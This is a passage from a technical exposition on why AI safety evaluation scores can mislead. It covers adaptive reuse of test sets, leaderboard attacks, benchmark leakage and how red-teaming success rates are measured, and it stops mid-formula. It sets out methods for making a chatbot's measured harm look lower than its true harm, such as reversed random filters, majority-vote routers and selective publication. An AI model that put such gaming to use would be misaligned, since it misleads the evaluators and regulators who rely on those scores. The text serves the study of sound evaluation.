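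Blum and Hardt's version doesn't reverse anything. It discards the guessers that scored below 50% and takes the majority of the rest, which gives about 57% in this example. With reversal, k guessers and n questions give a score of about

Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. As many guessers as questions would bring the score to 79%. To keep the error below 5 points, the test needs about 40 questions for every guesser, so linear growth is unavoidable for plain averages.

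The attacker never sees an answer and adapts only once, in the last submission. Hiding the test set therefore prevents copying but not this kind of overfitting.

The same thing can happen to a harm estimate. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards gives harmful replies to 10% of prompts in traffic, and its developers try 1,000 filters that each block half of all prompts by some meaningless rule, such as whether a scrambled code computed from the prompt is odd or even. Each filter lowers harm in traffic to 5%. In a test set of 10,000 prompts, about 1,000 would draw a harmful reply if no filter blocked them. The developers reverse each filter that happens to let through more than half of those 1,000, so that it blocks the prompts it used to allow, and then block whatever most of the filters would block. The combined filter stops about 79% of the harmful cases in the test set but only 50% of those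 in traffic. Harm measured on the test set is 2.1%, less than half of the true 5%.

Developers can fit a model to the test set without intending to. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who follows what looks like good practice. She has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (a holdout set is a test set kept apart from training), each with 10,000 attributes and a random yes-or-no label. She keeps only attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, and builds a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in training. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63% because she had already used that set to choose the attributes. No classifier could truly do better than 50%, since the labels were random.

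### Adding noise to the scores

The majority vote works because the scores show which guessers were lucky. An evaluator can hide this by adding random noise to each score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, five times that of the guessers' luck, the attacker often reverses the wrong guessers and the majority vote's score falls from 60% to about 52%. Each reported score is still within 5 points of the true average about 95% of the time.

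An attacker could average out the noise by submitting the same guesser many times. Twenty-five submissions would reduce the noise to half a point. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much noise is enough for a given number of answers, which requires measuring how much all the answers together reveal.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, found one in differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists had developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure A is differentially private if replacing one item in its data barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two test sets S and S′ that differ in one item, and any set O of possible outputs,

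P( A(S) is in O ) ≤ e^α · P( A(S′) is in O ) + β.

Here α limits how far one item can change the odds and β is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (The literature calls them ε and δ, but they are unrelated to the tolerance and failure probability.)

To see why this limits overfitting, take β = 0. If the scores are differentially private, so is anything the developers do with them, including producing the final model, because they have no other access to the test set. Replacing one test prompt with a fresh one therefore changes the probability of ending up with any particular model by a factor of at most e^α. Once the old prompt is out of the test set, it is like any other prompt the developers have never used for testing, so the model's expected harm score on it equals its expected population harm. Expected harm on a prompt in the test set can therefore differ from expected population harm by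 a factor of at most e^α. With α = 0.05, if the developers' process leads to models with an average population harm of 5%, their average test-set harm is between 4.8% and 5.3%.

Dwork and colleagues say that specialists already knew this result about averages. The new part was a proof that large errors are also unlikely. If the whole series of answers is private with α = 0.05 and β = 0, then 1,915 prompts are enough to keep the error in a model's test-set average below 5 points with 95% confidence, however the developers arrived at that model. The same guarantee takes 738 prompts if the model is fixed in advance.

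Most of the prompts are needed to make the whole series private. One prompt can change an average over n prompts by at most 1/n, so a larger test set needs less noise to hide each prompt. In the worst case the values of α for successive answers add up, which would again require a test set that grows linearly with k. But some answers shift the odds towards one version of the test set and others shift them away from it, so the effects partly cancel. With β at one in a million, the total α for 1,000 answers that each reveal very little is about 166 times the α for one answer, not 1,000 times. This total grows with √k, and the number of prompts that Dwork and colleagues need for k noisy answers grows with √k times a power of log k.

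They also describe a method whose test set only needs to grow as a power of log k, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible inputs. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100.

### The √k limit

If every answer must be accurate, a practical method can answer at most about n² adaptively chosen questions with n test items, so k questions need at least on the order of √k items. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved a limit of this kind in 2014, and Thomas Steinke and Ullman strengthened it soon afterwards. For 10,000 prompts, the limit would be 100 million models, give or take a constant factor.

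Elder (2017), in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis*, outlines the attack behind these proofs. The attacker asks questions whose accurate answers gradually reveal which items are in the sample, then asks about a property that differs between those items and the rest of the distribution. The proofs require either that the evaluator has limited computing power and certain standard codes are hard to break, or that the data have on the order of n² attributes. The attacker must also know the true distribution.

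Elder considers this last condition unrealistic, because an analyst who already knew the distribution would have nothing to learn from the data. He proposes a version of the problem in which both sides start with the same prior beliefs and the known proofs no longer apply. Even in this version, he constructs a case in which a large family of methods, including counterparts of all those proposed up to then, fails after about n⁴ questions.

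His objection is weaker for safety tests. A company that runs a chatbot sees all of its traffic, while an outside evaluator has only a sample, so the company may well know the distribution better than the evaluator. The attack would still require the company to build models solely to extract information about the test set.

### Answering only when the developer has overfitted

An evaluator can get below √k by saying less. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues also call Thresholdout, relies on the fact that developers normally have data of their own. In a safety test, these would be prompts from the same distribution that the developers can use freely. The evaluator keeps a separate holdout set and handles each model as follows:

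1. Compute the model's average harm on the developers' prompts and on the holdout prompts.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the evaluator adds a little noise, report the average on the developers' prompts.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget of B such corrections.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and a model's harm is 3% on the developers' prompts. If its harm is 5% on the holdout set, the developers will probably get back the 3% they already knew and learn only that the two sets roughly agree. If it is 9% on the holdout set, they will get a figure near 9% and use up one of their corrections.

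The required size of the holdout set grows with log k and, apart from logarithmic factors, with √B. Developers who rarely overfit can therefore ask very many questions. In the simulation with 10,000 random attributes, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold. When 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

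Dwork and colleagues used less noise in these simulations than their proof requires, and they write that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. With the proof's constants, evaluating 1,000 models with ten corrections and a tolerance of 5 points would take about 69 million holdout prompts. An evaluator who uses Thresholdout with a realistic test set therefore relies more on simulations than on the theorem.

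### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's Ladder does without a second data set. It gives up on estimating every model and tracks only the best result so far, which is what a competition needs. For a harm test, it would work like this:

1. Compute the new model's test-set harm, without revealing it.
2. If this is lower than the best reported value by more than a step η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
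3. Otherwise, repeat the old best value.

The proof counts feedback histories again. Harm can't fall below zero, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. In every other round the developers learn only that they haven't made one. To write down a whole history, it is enough to list the rounds with improvements and the new values, which takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

bits. The number of rounds appears only inside the logarithm. With a step of 1.67 points, which leaves 3.33 points of a 5-point tolerance for sampling error, the union bound requires about 347,000 prompts for 1,000 rounds and 540,000 for a million. If the evaluator reported every score to 0.1 points, the counting argument would require 1.39 billion for a million rounds.

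The majority-vote attack also loses most of its power against the Ladder. Of 1,000 random guessers in a row, only about seven will beat all those before them, even if the evaluator requires no minimum improvement. The attacker learns nothing about the others, and a majority vote among the seven scores about 52%. Blum and Hardt tested the attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Standard scoring, as on the competition site Kaggle, gave a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random submissions. They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the Ladder's ranking differed from the original only by statistically insignificant amounts.

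In these experiments they used a version that automatically sets the step to roughly the standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one so far. They describe its significance test as mainly heuristic because the models aren't independent of the test set.

The table below compares the methods, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column shows how the size of the test set must grow with the number of models k at a fixed tolerance.

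| Method | What the developers learn | Growth with k |
|---|---|---|
| List of models fixed in advance | Every score | log k |
| Plain averages with adaptive reuse | Every score | k |
| Noisy averages | Every score, with noise | √k |
| Thresholdout with B corrections | Whether their own estimate holds up | √B · log k |
| Ladder | The best score so far | log k |

The Ladder suits a company that wants to know the harm of its best model so far. Its drawback for safety work is that a regulator who has to approve each model separately gets no estimate for any model that fails to set a record.

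Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder may explain why heavily used test sets often remain reliable. Developers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best behave as though the evaluator were using the Ladder, even when every score is public.

### Several kinds of harm

This explanation assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the protection can disappear when a benchmark has several criteria. A safety test might report separate harm rates for cyberattacks, medical advice and self-harm, and users may weight these differently. Each weighting produces its own ranking and leader.

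In their set-up, a developer submits a model in each round and somebody requests a weighting. The evaluator reports only the best weighted score among all models so far. With one fixed weighting, this is the problem the Ladder solves.

Three models tested in turn on two criteria might have harm rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. If both criteria count equally, the second model has an average harm rate of 40%, compared with 50% for the first. If only the second criterion counts, the third model has the lowest rate, 10%. Each model therefore has the lowest harm rate so far under some weighting, although none is better than another on both criteria. Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible sequence in which each model beats all earlier ones by at least a given margin under some permitted weighting. If users may choose any weighting, this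 length can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

A long sequence of this kind lets a developer extract answers that the Ladder would have withheld. To learn the average of some function over the hidden distribution, the developer builds a model whose harm rates match the next entry in the sequence but are all shifted by a small amount that depends on the function. The margin is larger than any possible shift, so the model is always the best under its weighting and the evaluator has to report its score. The developer subtracts the known part from that score to get the answer. The evaluator then answers one arbitrary question per round, so the √k limit of Steinke and Ullman applies.

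For a fixed tolerance and failure probability, the size of the test set therefore depends on the number of criteria, d:

- if d is fixed, the test set has to grow with log k;
- if d is at least some constant times log k, it has to grow with √k.

In between, the penalty for adaptive reuse rises exponentially with d until it reaches √k. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 models with 36 criteria, three times the base-2 logarithm of 4,096. In a simulation with such sequences and 2,000 test items, changing the weighting from round to round made the error more than four times as large as using a single weighting.

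Giving the developer less feedback no longer helps much, because the √k result holds even if the weightings are fixed in advance and the evaluator names only the winning model. The developer can submit pairs of models, one with the unknown quantity built in and one with a known threshold, and use the winners to narrow down the unknown quantity.

Restricting the weightings helps. If users may look at one criterion at a time but not combine them, each criterion can produce only a limited number of clear records. With ten criteria and a margin of 5 points, the longest sequence has 201 models. Under this restriction, the penalty would reach √k only if the number of criteria were on the order of k, rather than log k. But users who care about a mixture of harms can't find out which model is best for them.

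### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also propose a version of the Ladder for several criteria. The evaluator keeps a list of harm profiles, each consisting of one model's harm rates on all criteria. When a new model arrives, the evaluator checks whether it would improve the best score by more than a set margin under any permitted weighting of the criteria. The check covers every permitted weighting because a model that scores badly under the one just requested may be the best under the next. If the model passes, the evaluator adds some noise to its profile and puts it on the list. Otherwise the list doesn't change. The evaluator answers every request using only the list.

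The check is also noisy. It uses a technique from differential privacy, and the test set size it requires depends mainly on the number of "yes" answers. Frontier capacity limits that number, so for a fixed number of criteria the test set has to grow only with log k. If the capacity is very large, the evaluator does better to ignore the list and report the best score with noise, which requires a test set that grows with √k.

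The proven limit on "yes" answers is too high to be useful in practice. With five criteria and a tolerance of 5 points, it is 801⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is more than the number of models anyone will test. The real capacity may be much smaller, but nobody has shown this. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler mechanisms could work at realistic sample sizes.

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

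To see whether the problem arises with real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked four benchmarks that have between five and ten criteria. They used published records of models' results on each question, so they didn't have to run any models. For each benchmark, they chose two models with complementary strengths. They then created thousands of routers, each of which uses a random rule, fixed beforehand, to decide which of the two models answers each question.

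They divided the remaining questions into a reused set, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out set twice as large, which they used only at the end. The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback, as with the Ladder, revealed a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The last submission was a majority vote among the routers that had looked promising from the feedback.

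They repeated each attack 250 times with different splits, using 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others. The score gap in the table is the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on the held-out set during an attack. One attack in ten had a larger gap than the value shown. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

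| Benchmark | Reused questions | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
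| Average | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. Some of each gap is ordinary sampling error, especially on LiveBench with its 204 reused questions, so the difference between the gaps under the two kinds of feedback is more informative than either gap alone. Much of that difference comes from how many routers the attacker learned about. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 1,000 random routers per attack, compared with about two for scalar feedback.

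Allouah and Duchi then required a minimum improvement before releasing feedback. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 67% under Pareto feedback and 8% under scalar feedback. Wider margins reduced false winners further, but very wide margins held back real improvements and made the published scores less accurate. Many public leaderboards show every model's score on every task, which gives an attacker more information than either kind of feedback in the experiment.

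In these deliberate attacks, the researchers picked pairs of models that suited the purpose and submitted thousands of random routers that no developer would want to use. Allouah and Duchi stress that the results establish a vulnerability but not how often it arises in ordinary development. Studies of older, single-score benchmarks have mostly been reassuring. Real models also tend to resemble one another, so the sequences of records they produce may be much shorter than the theory allows. To find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided the development of later models and check whether the gains hold up on fresh questions.

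## What reuse and leakage have done to real test sets

Deliberate attacks on a reused test set show what could go wrong, but most developers are only trying to build a better model. Researchers measure how much ordinary development distorts scores by comparing models' results on an old test set with their results on data that didn't influence the models.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, for almost a decade to develop image classifiers, often tuning their models on the same images they reported results for. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection the original came from, and two of the researchers labelled them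 under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, paid crowd workers to check them, and kept 10,000.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Some of the results, as error rates, were:

| Test set and model | Error on old images | Error on new images | Old rank | New rank |
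|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 64 | 64 |

Sampling error was only about 1 point, so either the models had overfitted to the old images or the new images were harder. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because their developers had the most test results to learn from. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

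Recht and colleagues therefore suspected that the new images were harder, and they tested how much the choice of images affects accuracy. For each Flickr photograph, they recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the category in question. They then built three test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old images when the photographs were chosen to match the old test set's agreement rates, 3.2 points lower when at least 70% of workers had accepted each photograph, and 2.1 points higher with the ten most accepted photographs in each category. Changing the selection rule therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points. The selection rule doesn't explain the original drop, though, because accuracy fell most on the set that best matched the old one.

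The results also don't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. According to Recht and colleagues, detecting it would probably take a second test set from exactly the same distribution, and they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition site Kaggle routinely creates such pairs of test sets. It divides a competition's hidden test data into two parts, as Blum and Hardt describe. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. If the division is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so any difference between the scores beyond sampling error is due to overfitting.

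In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues analysed more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and, by Allouah and Duchi's account, found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the public scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site's first 15 years, likewise finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though both can vary considerably. There are exceptions, and Blum and Hardt mention numerous forum posts about inflated public scores. The two scores can also move together while staying several points apart, so the public score can be inaccurate even when it tracks the private one.

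### How similar models protect a test set

One explanation for these mostly reassuring results, drawn from the Ladder, is that developers respond only to clear improvements. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives another, that the models are similar to each other. It defines the similarity of two models as the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. For 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity was 0.85. It would have been 0.62 if the models had made their mistakes independently.

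The estimates for similar models tend to fail on the same draws of the test set, and the union bound ignores this overlap. Mania and colleagues account for it by counting one model's full failure probability and adding, for each of the others, only the probability that its estimate fails while the first model's estimate is nearly right. That probability is small when the two models agree on most inputs.

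"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" calculates how many models can be evaluated on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with every estimate within 1 point of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound allows only about 550 models fixed in advance. An exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy allows 257,397, and accounting for similarity between the models raises this about fourfold, to roughly a million. Most of the improvement over Hoeffding therefore comes from using the actual error rate, not from similarity.

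A stronger assumption gives about 100 million models. It supposes that every model gets some easy images right and that the models fail independently on the rest. Real models don't quite fit this, since all 66 got the same 4.7% of the images wrong, but Mania and colleagues argue that the departure probably makes the estimate conservative. Even so, 100 million models are not many when developers adapt to results, because 26 rounds of pass-or-fail feedback already allow for 67 million possible models. Similarity between models can explain why real test sets last longer than the worst case suggests, but it doesn't provide a useful guarantee for long adaptive development.

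An evaluator using this argument has to compare the observed similarity with the similarity expected by chance. Two chatbots that each respond harmfully to 5% of prompts would agree on 90.5% of all prompts even if their failures were independent.

### Tuning directly on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured one kind of reuse in a controlled experiment. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. Textbooks recommend choosing them on a separate validation set, but many developers use the test set.

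In each run, the researchers drew new training, validation and test sets from one pool of data and trained the same kind of model with 30 random settings. They then picked the model that did best on the validation set and the one that did best on the test set, and compared the two on the test set. They did this 30 times for each of eight kinds of model on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all. For three of the benchmarks, the results in percentage points were:

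| Benchmark | Average gain from test tuning | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 48% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 13% |

The ranges cover the eight kinds of model. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When there was no gain, it was nearly always because the same settings had won on both sets. The researchers also ran the selected CIFAR-10 settings on the new images collected by Recht and colleagues. The two ways of tuning gave about the same accuracy on those images, so the gain was specific to the original test set.

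Comparing the gain with random variation makes test tuning look less harmful than it is. Random variation raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it averages out over many runs. The gain from tuning on the test set can't be negative, so repeating the experiment doesn't remove it.

When all the developers tuned the same way, the rankings barely changed. The best model was the same on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of adjacently ranked models swapped places. But the order can change if only some developers tune on the test set. On MNIST-1D, the second-best model scored 64.96% after tuning on the test set, more than the 64.59% that the best model scored after tuning on the validation set.

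The models were small, with at most 142 million parameters, and a random search doesn't use earlier results to choose the next settings. The search was also short, with only 30 settings, although a rerun with 100 settings for one model gave similar results. Fregonara and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of a single search, while many groups may adapt to a public test set over several years.

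### Publishing only the best result

Developers can also distort a comparison by choosing which results to publish. Allouah and Duchi note that language-model rankings are commercially valuable, which gives developers an incentive to game evaluations. Suppose a company privately tests 20 versions of its chatbot on 738 prompts and publishes only the lowest harm score. If every version has a population harm of 5% and their sampling errors are independent, the published figure will be about 3.5% on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it will be about 3.8%.

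The company can build all 20 versions before the first test, so it doesn't need to adapt them to test results. Anyone who knows the number of versions can correct for it with the union bound, which widens the tolerance from 5 points to 6.7. A reader who sees one published score will assume the company tested one model.

### When test questions leak

Each time developers reuse a test set, the scores give them a few bits of information about it. Leakage puts the prompts or their answers into the training data, where a model can learn them directly. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Training text collected from the web may include the test. Some developers also collect the prompts that users send to their models, so an evaluator can leak a secret test just by running it. Developers who train a small model on text generated by a larger one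 may also pass on test questions that the larger model had learned.

Comparisons of old and new questions suggest that the effect can be large. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a sceptical review of language-model benchmarks, cites results from SciEval, a science test that can generate new questions. GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right, but only 26% of the newly generated ones. The review also cites an estimate that familiarity with the tasks had raised the GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks by about 20 points compared with newer ones. These are early models, and the tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so the figures can't be carried over to the harm scores of current chatbots.

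Fodor attributes the SciEval gap to contamination, but the new questions may simply have been harder, as the new ImageNet photographs seem to have been. Models trained before the original test was published can help separate the two explanations, because they can't have trained on it. Suppose one of these older chatbots responds harmfully to 10% of the published prompts and 12% of fresh ones, while a newer chatbot's rate rises from 3% to 9%. The fresh prompts seem slightly harder, but that probably doesn't fully explain a threefold increase, and leakage is a likely cause of the rest.

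### What a leaked test set can still show

Talwar asks what an evaluator can learn if the developer may have seen the entire test set. In his set-up, the developer and the evaluator receive the same n samples. The developer can then build any model whatsoever, and the evaluator sees only its outputs on those samples. Harm is evaluable if some estimator satisfies both

E[ max over all f of (estimate − L(f)) ] ≤ e(n) and

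E[ max over all f of (L(f) − estimate) ] ≤ e(n),

where e(n) goes to zero as n grows and the average E is over draws of the test set. This is a demanding kind of uniform guarantee, because the family contains every possible model, including those that behave well only on the test prompts.

It can still hold if a small number of prompts make up most of the traffic. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, which users will often ask about the price of a monthly pass. If the chatbot answers that question well, it doesn't matter whether it learned the answer from the test. He calls a distribution amenable if, for every number t, some set of at most t inputs carries all but a share aₜ of the probability, and aₜ approaches zero as t grows.

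For such distributions, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the samples into two parts and record the model's harm scores on the first.
2. For each prompt in the second part that also appears in the first, use the recorded score.
3. Count every other prompt in the second part as harmful.
4. Average over the second part.

Suppose that k prompts carry all but a share γ of traffic, and that each reply is either harmful or harmless. The estimate is then within 3α + γ of population harm, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, if the number of samples is

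n = k·ln(k/δ)/α + 2·(k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/α².

The first term provides enough samples to include nearly all the common prompts, and the second provides enough to measure how often they occur. Without the second term, a developer could make the model harmful on just the common prompts that the sample under-represents.

In a power-law distribution, the i-th most common prompt has a probability proportional to 1/i^θ. Talwar notes that if θ is above 1, the share of traffic outside the t most common prompts is at most 1/t^(θ−1). For a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, with α = 0.01, γ = 0.02 and δ = 0.025, the formula gives:

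| θ | Prompts that carry 98% of traffic | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 819,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,500 | 38 million |
| 1.1 | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

A fresh test set would need 738 prompts in every row. A company whose logs show how often each prompt occurs can avoid much of the extra testing. In the first row, it could run the chatbot on the 50 common prompts, weight the results by frequency, and treat the remaining 2% of traffic as unknown.

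Every other estimator also needs common prompts. A model that is harmless everywhere and one that is harmless only on the sample must again get the same estimate, so for at least one of them the average error is at least half the share of traffic outside the sample. The average error can therefore fall to 5 points with n samples only if some set of n prompts carries at least 90% of traffic. Talwar's proof assumes the developer can build the worst possible model for each sample, and he leaves open whether reasonable restrictions on the developer would help.

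Every distribution over finite texts is amenable, because all such texts can be put in a numbered list, but in practice it matters how long the list of common inputs has to be. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts in which 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of word occurrences, so a moderate number of words might be enough to test a text-to-speech system. He also cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 kinds of task. But a request to write an email can be harmless or part of a fraud, so grouping prompts by task helps only if the chatbot is equally harmful on every prompt in a group.

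Talwar's second procedure uses the samples to estimate how concentrated the traffic is, so the evaluator doesn't have to know this in advance. It produces upper and lower limits on harm that are valid for any distribution. If 40% of the prompts in new samples had never appeared before, and the chatbot replied harmlessly to all the others, the limits would be roughly 0% and 40%, before allowing for sampling error.

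### Querying the model on new inputs

For a harm test, the simplest remedy is to draw fresh prompts after the developer has finished the model. A judge can score the replies without an answer key, and it doesn't matter if the model has memorised the old prompts.

In other kinds of test, new questions may be easy to find but their correct answers hard to get. Talwar shows that an evaluator can sometimes combine leaked questions, whose answers are known, with fresh ones whose answers aren't. His method uses self-correctors, which computer scientists developed to check programs that may contain errors.

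For example, suppose the questions are random strings of zeros and ones, and the correct answer is whether certain secret positions contain an odd number of ones. To test the model on a leaked string x, the evaluator can generate a new random string r and make a third string by flipping each digit of x where r has a one. The correct answer for x is "odd" exactly when the correct answers for r and the third string differ, so the evaluator can ask the model about r and the third string and work out what its answers imply for x. If the model has memorised the leaked answers but uses the wrong secret positions everywhere else, the implied answers will be wrong for about half of the leaked strings.

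For strings of d digits, the numbers of leaked examples and fresh strings this method needs both grow with d/α², apart from logarithmic factors. With high probability, its estimate is at least as high as the true error, though it can be several times too high.

The method needs an exact rule linking the answers to different questions, and requests for dangerous help have no such rule. A looser check is to reword a leaked prompt and see whether the chatbot still refuses. Talwar compares self-correction with a similar check on multiple-choice tests, where several models' scores dropped significantly after researchers shuffled the answer options.

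### Correct rankings and wrong harm rates

Even if reuse and leakage don't change how the models rank, the scores may be far from the true rates. The best model on the old CIFAR-10 images was also the best on the new ones, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If these had been harm rates, the model would have met a regulator's limit of 2% on the old test set and exceeded it on the new one.

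Recht and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to illustrate how this can happen. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill s. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Raising the average difficulty μ lowers every classifier's accuracy but never changes their order. The same could happen with harm. Suppose three chatbots respond harmfully to 1%, 2% and 5% of test prompts, and prompts in real traffic are harder to handle safely, which raises the quantity inside Φ by 0.5 for each chatbot. Their harm rates in traffic are then 3.4%, 6.0% and 12.6%. The test ranks the chatbots correctly but understates each one's harm rate by a factor of 2.5 or more.

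Correcting old scores using the pattern that links them to new ones requires fresh data to estimate that pattern, and a model that had trained on leaked prompts might not follow it. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described this pattern well. For the best model, however, the line predicts an error rate of 6.4% on the new images, while the measured rate was 4.5%. A curve based on Φ fits better.

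## Red-teaming that chooses inputs after seeing the model

When developers reuse a test set, their models come to depend on its inputs. In red-teaming, the inputs depend on the model, because testers study its replies and choose the next prompt to make it fail. They find failures that a random sample would probably miss, but their success rate doesn't estimate average harm. Finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

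### Average harm and success under search

Suppose one chatbot gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, whatever the prompt. A second chatbot always replies harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the others. Both have a population harm of 1%. If an attacker sends each prompt 100 times, the first chatbot gives at least one harmful reply to about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but the second does so for only 1%.

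If p(x) is the chance of a harmful reply to prompt x, and attempts are independent, an attacker with k attempts per prompt succeeds on a share of prompts equal to

the average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k.

With one attempt, the chance of getting a harmful reply to a randomly drawn prompt equals the average harm. With several attempts at the same prompt, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply also depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. If average harm is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts can be anywhere from 1% to 63%, so even a perfect estimate of average harm leaves that chance largely undetermined. An evaluator who wants to narrow the range has to collect several replies to each prompt.

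The comparison changes again if the attacker doesn't care which request succeeds. Sending 100 different prompts once each gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply with either chatbot. The second chatbot is then more useful to the attacker, because a prompt that has worked on it once will work every time.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a stable average can hide differences between requests. They tested 100 harmful requests at various temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The average success rate of a single attempt was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same reply every time, so repeating a request gains nothing.

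They argue that an attack success rate is meaningful only as an estimate of a defined quantity. Testers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, what the attacker can do, and how they combine repeated attempts. Otherwise they may compare rates that measure different things. For instance, an attack that works 2% of the time on any prompt succeeds at least once on about 64% of prompts if it gets 50 attempts at each, so it would look better than an attack that works on 40% of prompts at the first attempt.

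Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, and its errors are independent, a completely harmless model will appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 100 attempts at each. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to judge success and cites evidence that success rates vary with the attack budget and the model's configuration.

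In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises. Crowdsourced teams of human testers with limited time also typically concentrated on harms that were easy to elicit, so harder areas may have gone completely untested. The number of failures found in each area therefore depends on where the testers looked as well as how the model behaves.

### Freezing the failures that a search found

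Red-teamers often keep their prompts for later use. One developer published 38,961 attacks, which Feffer and colleagues say can help test other models. But a set of known failures is a poor substitute for a random sample, even when testing the model that produced them.

Suppose testers send 10,000 random prompts to each of the two chatbots and freeze the prompts that got harmful replies, about 100 for each. When they run the frozen prompts again, the second chatbot fails on all of them and the first on about one. In general, the chance that a prompt enters the frozen set is proportional to p(x), so the expected harm rate on the second run is

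L + (variance of p(x) across prompts) / L,

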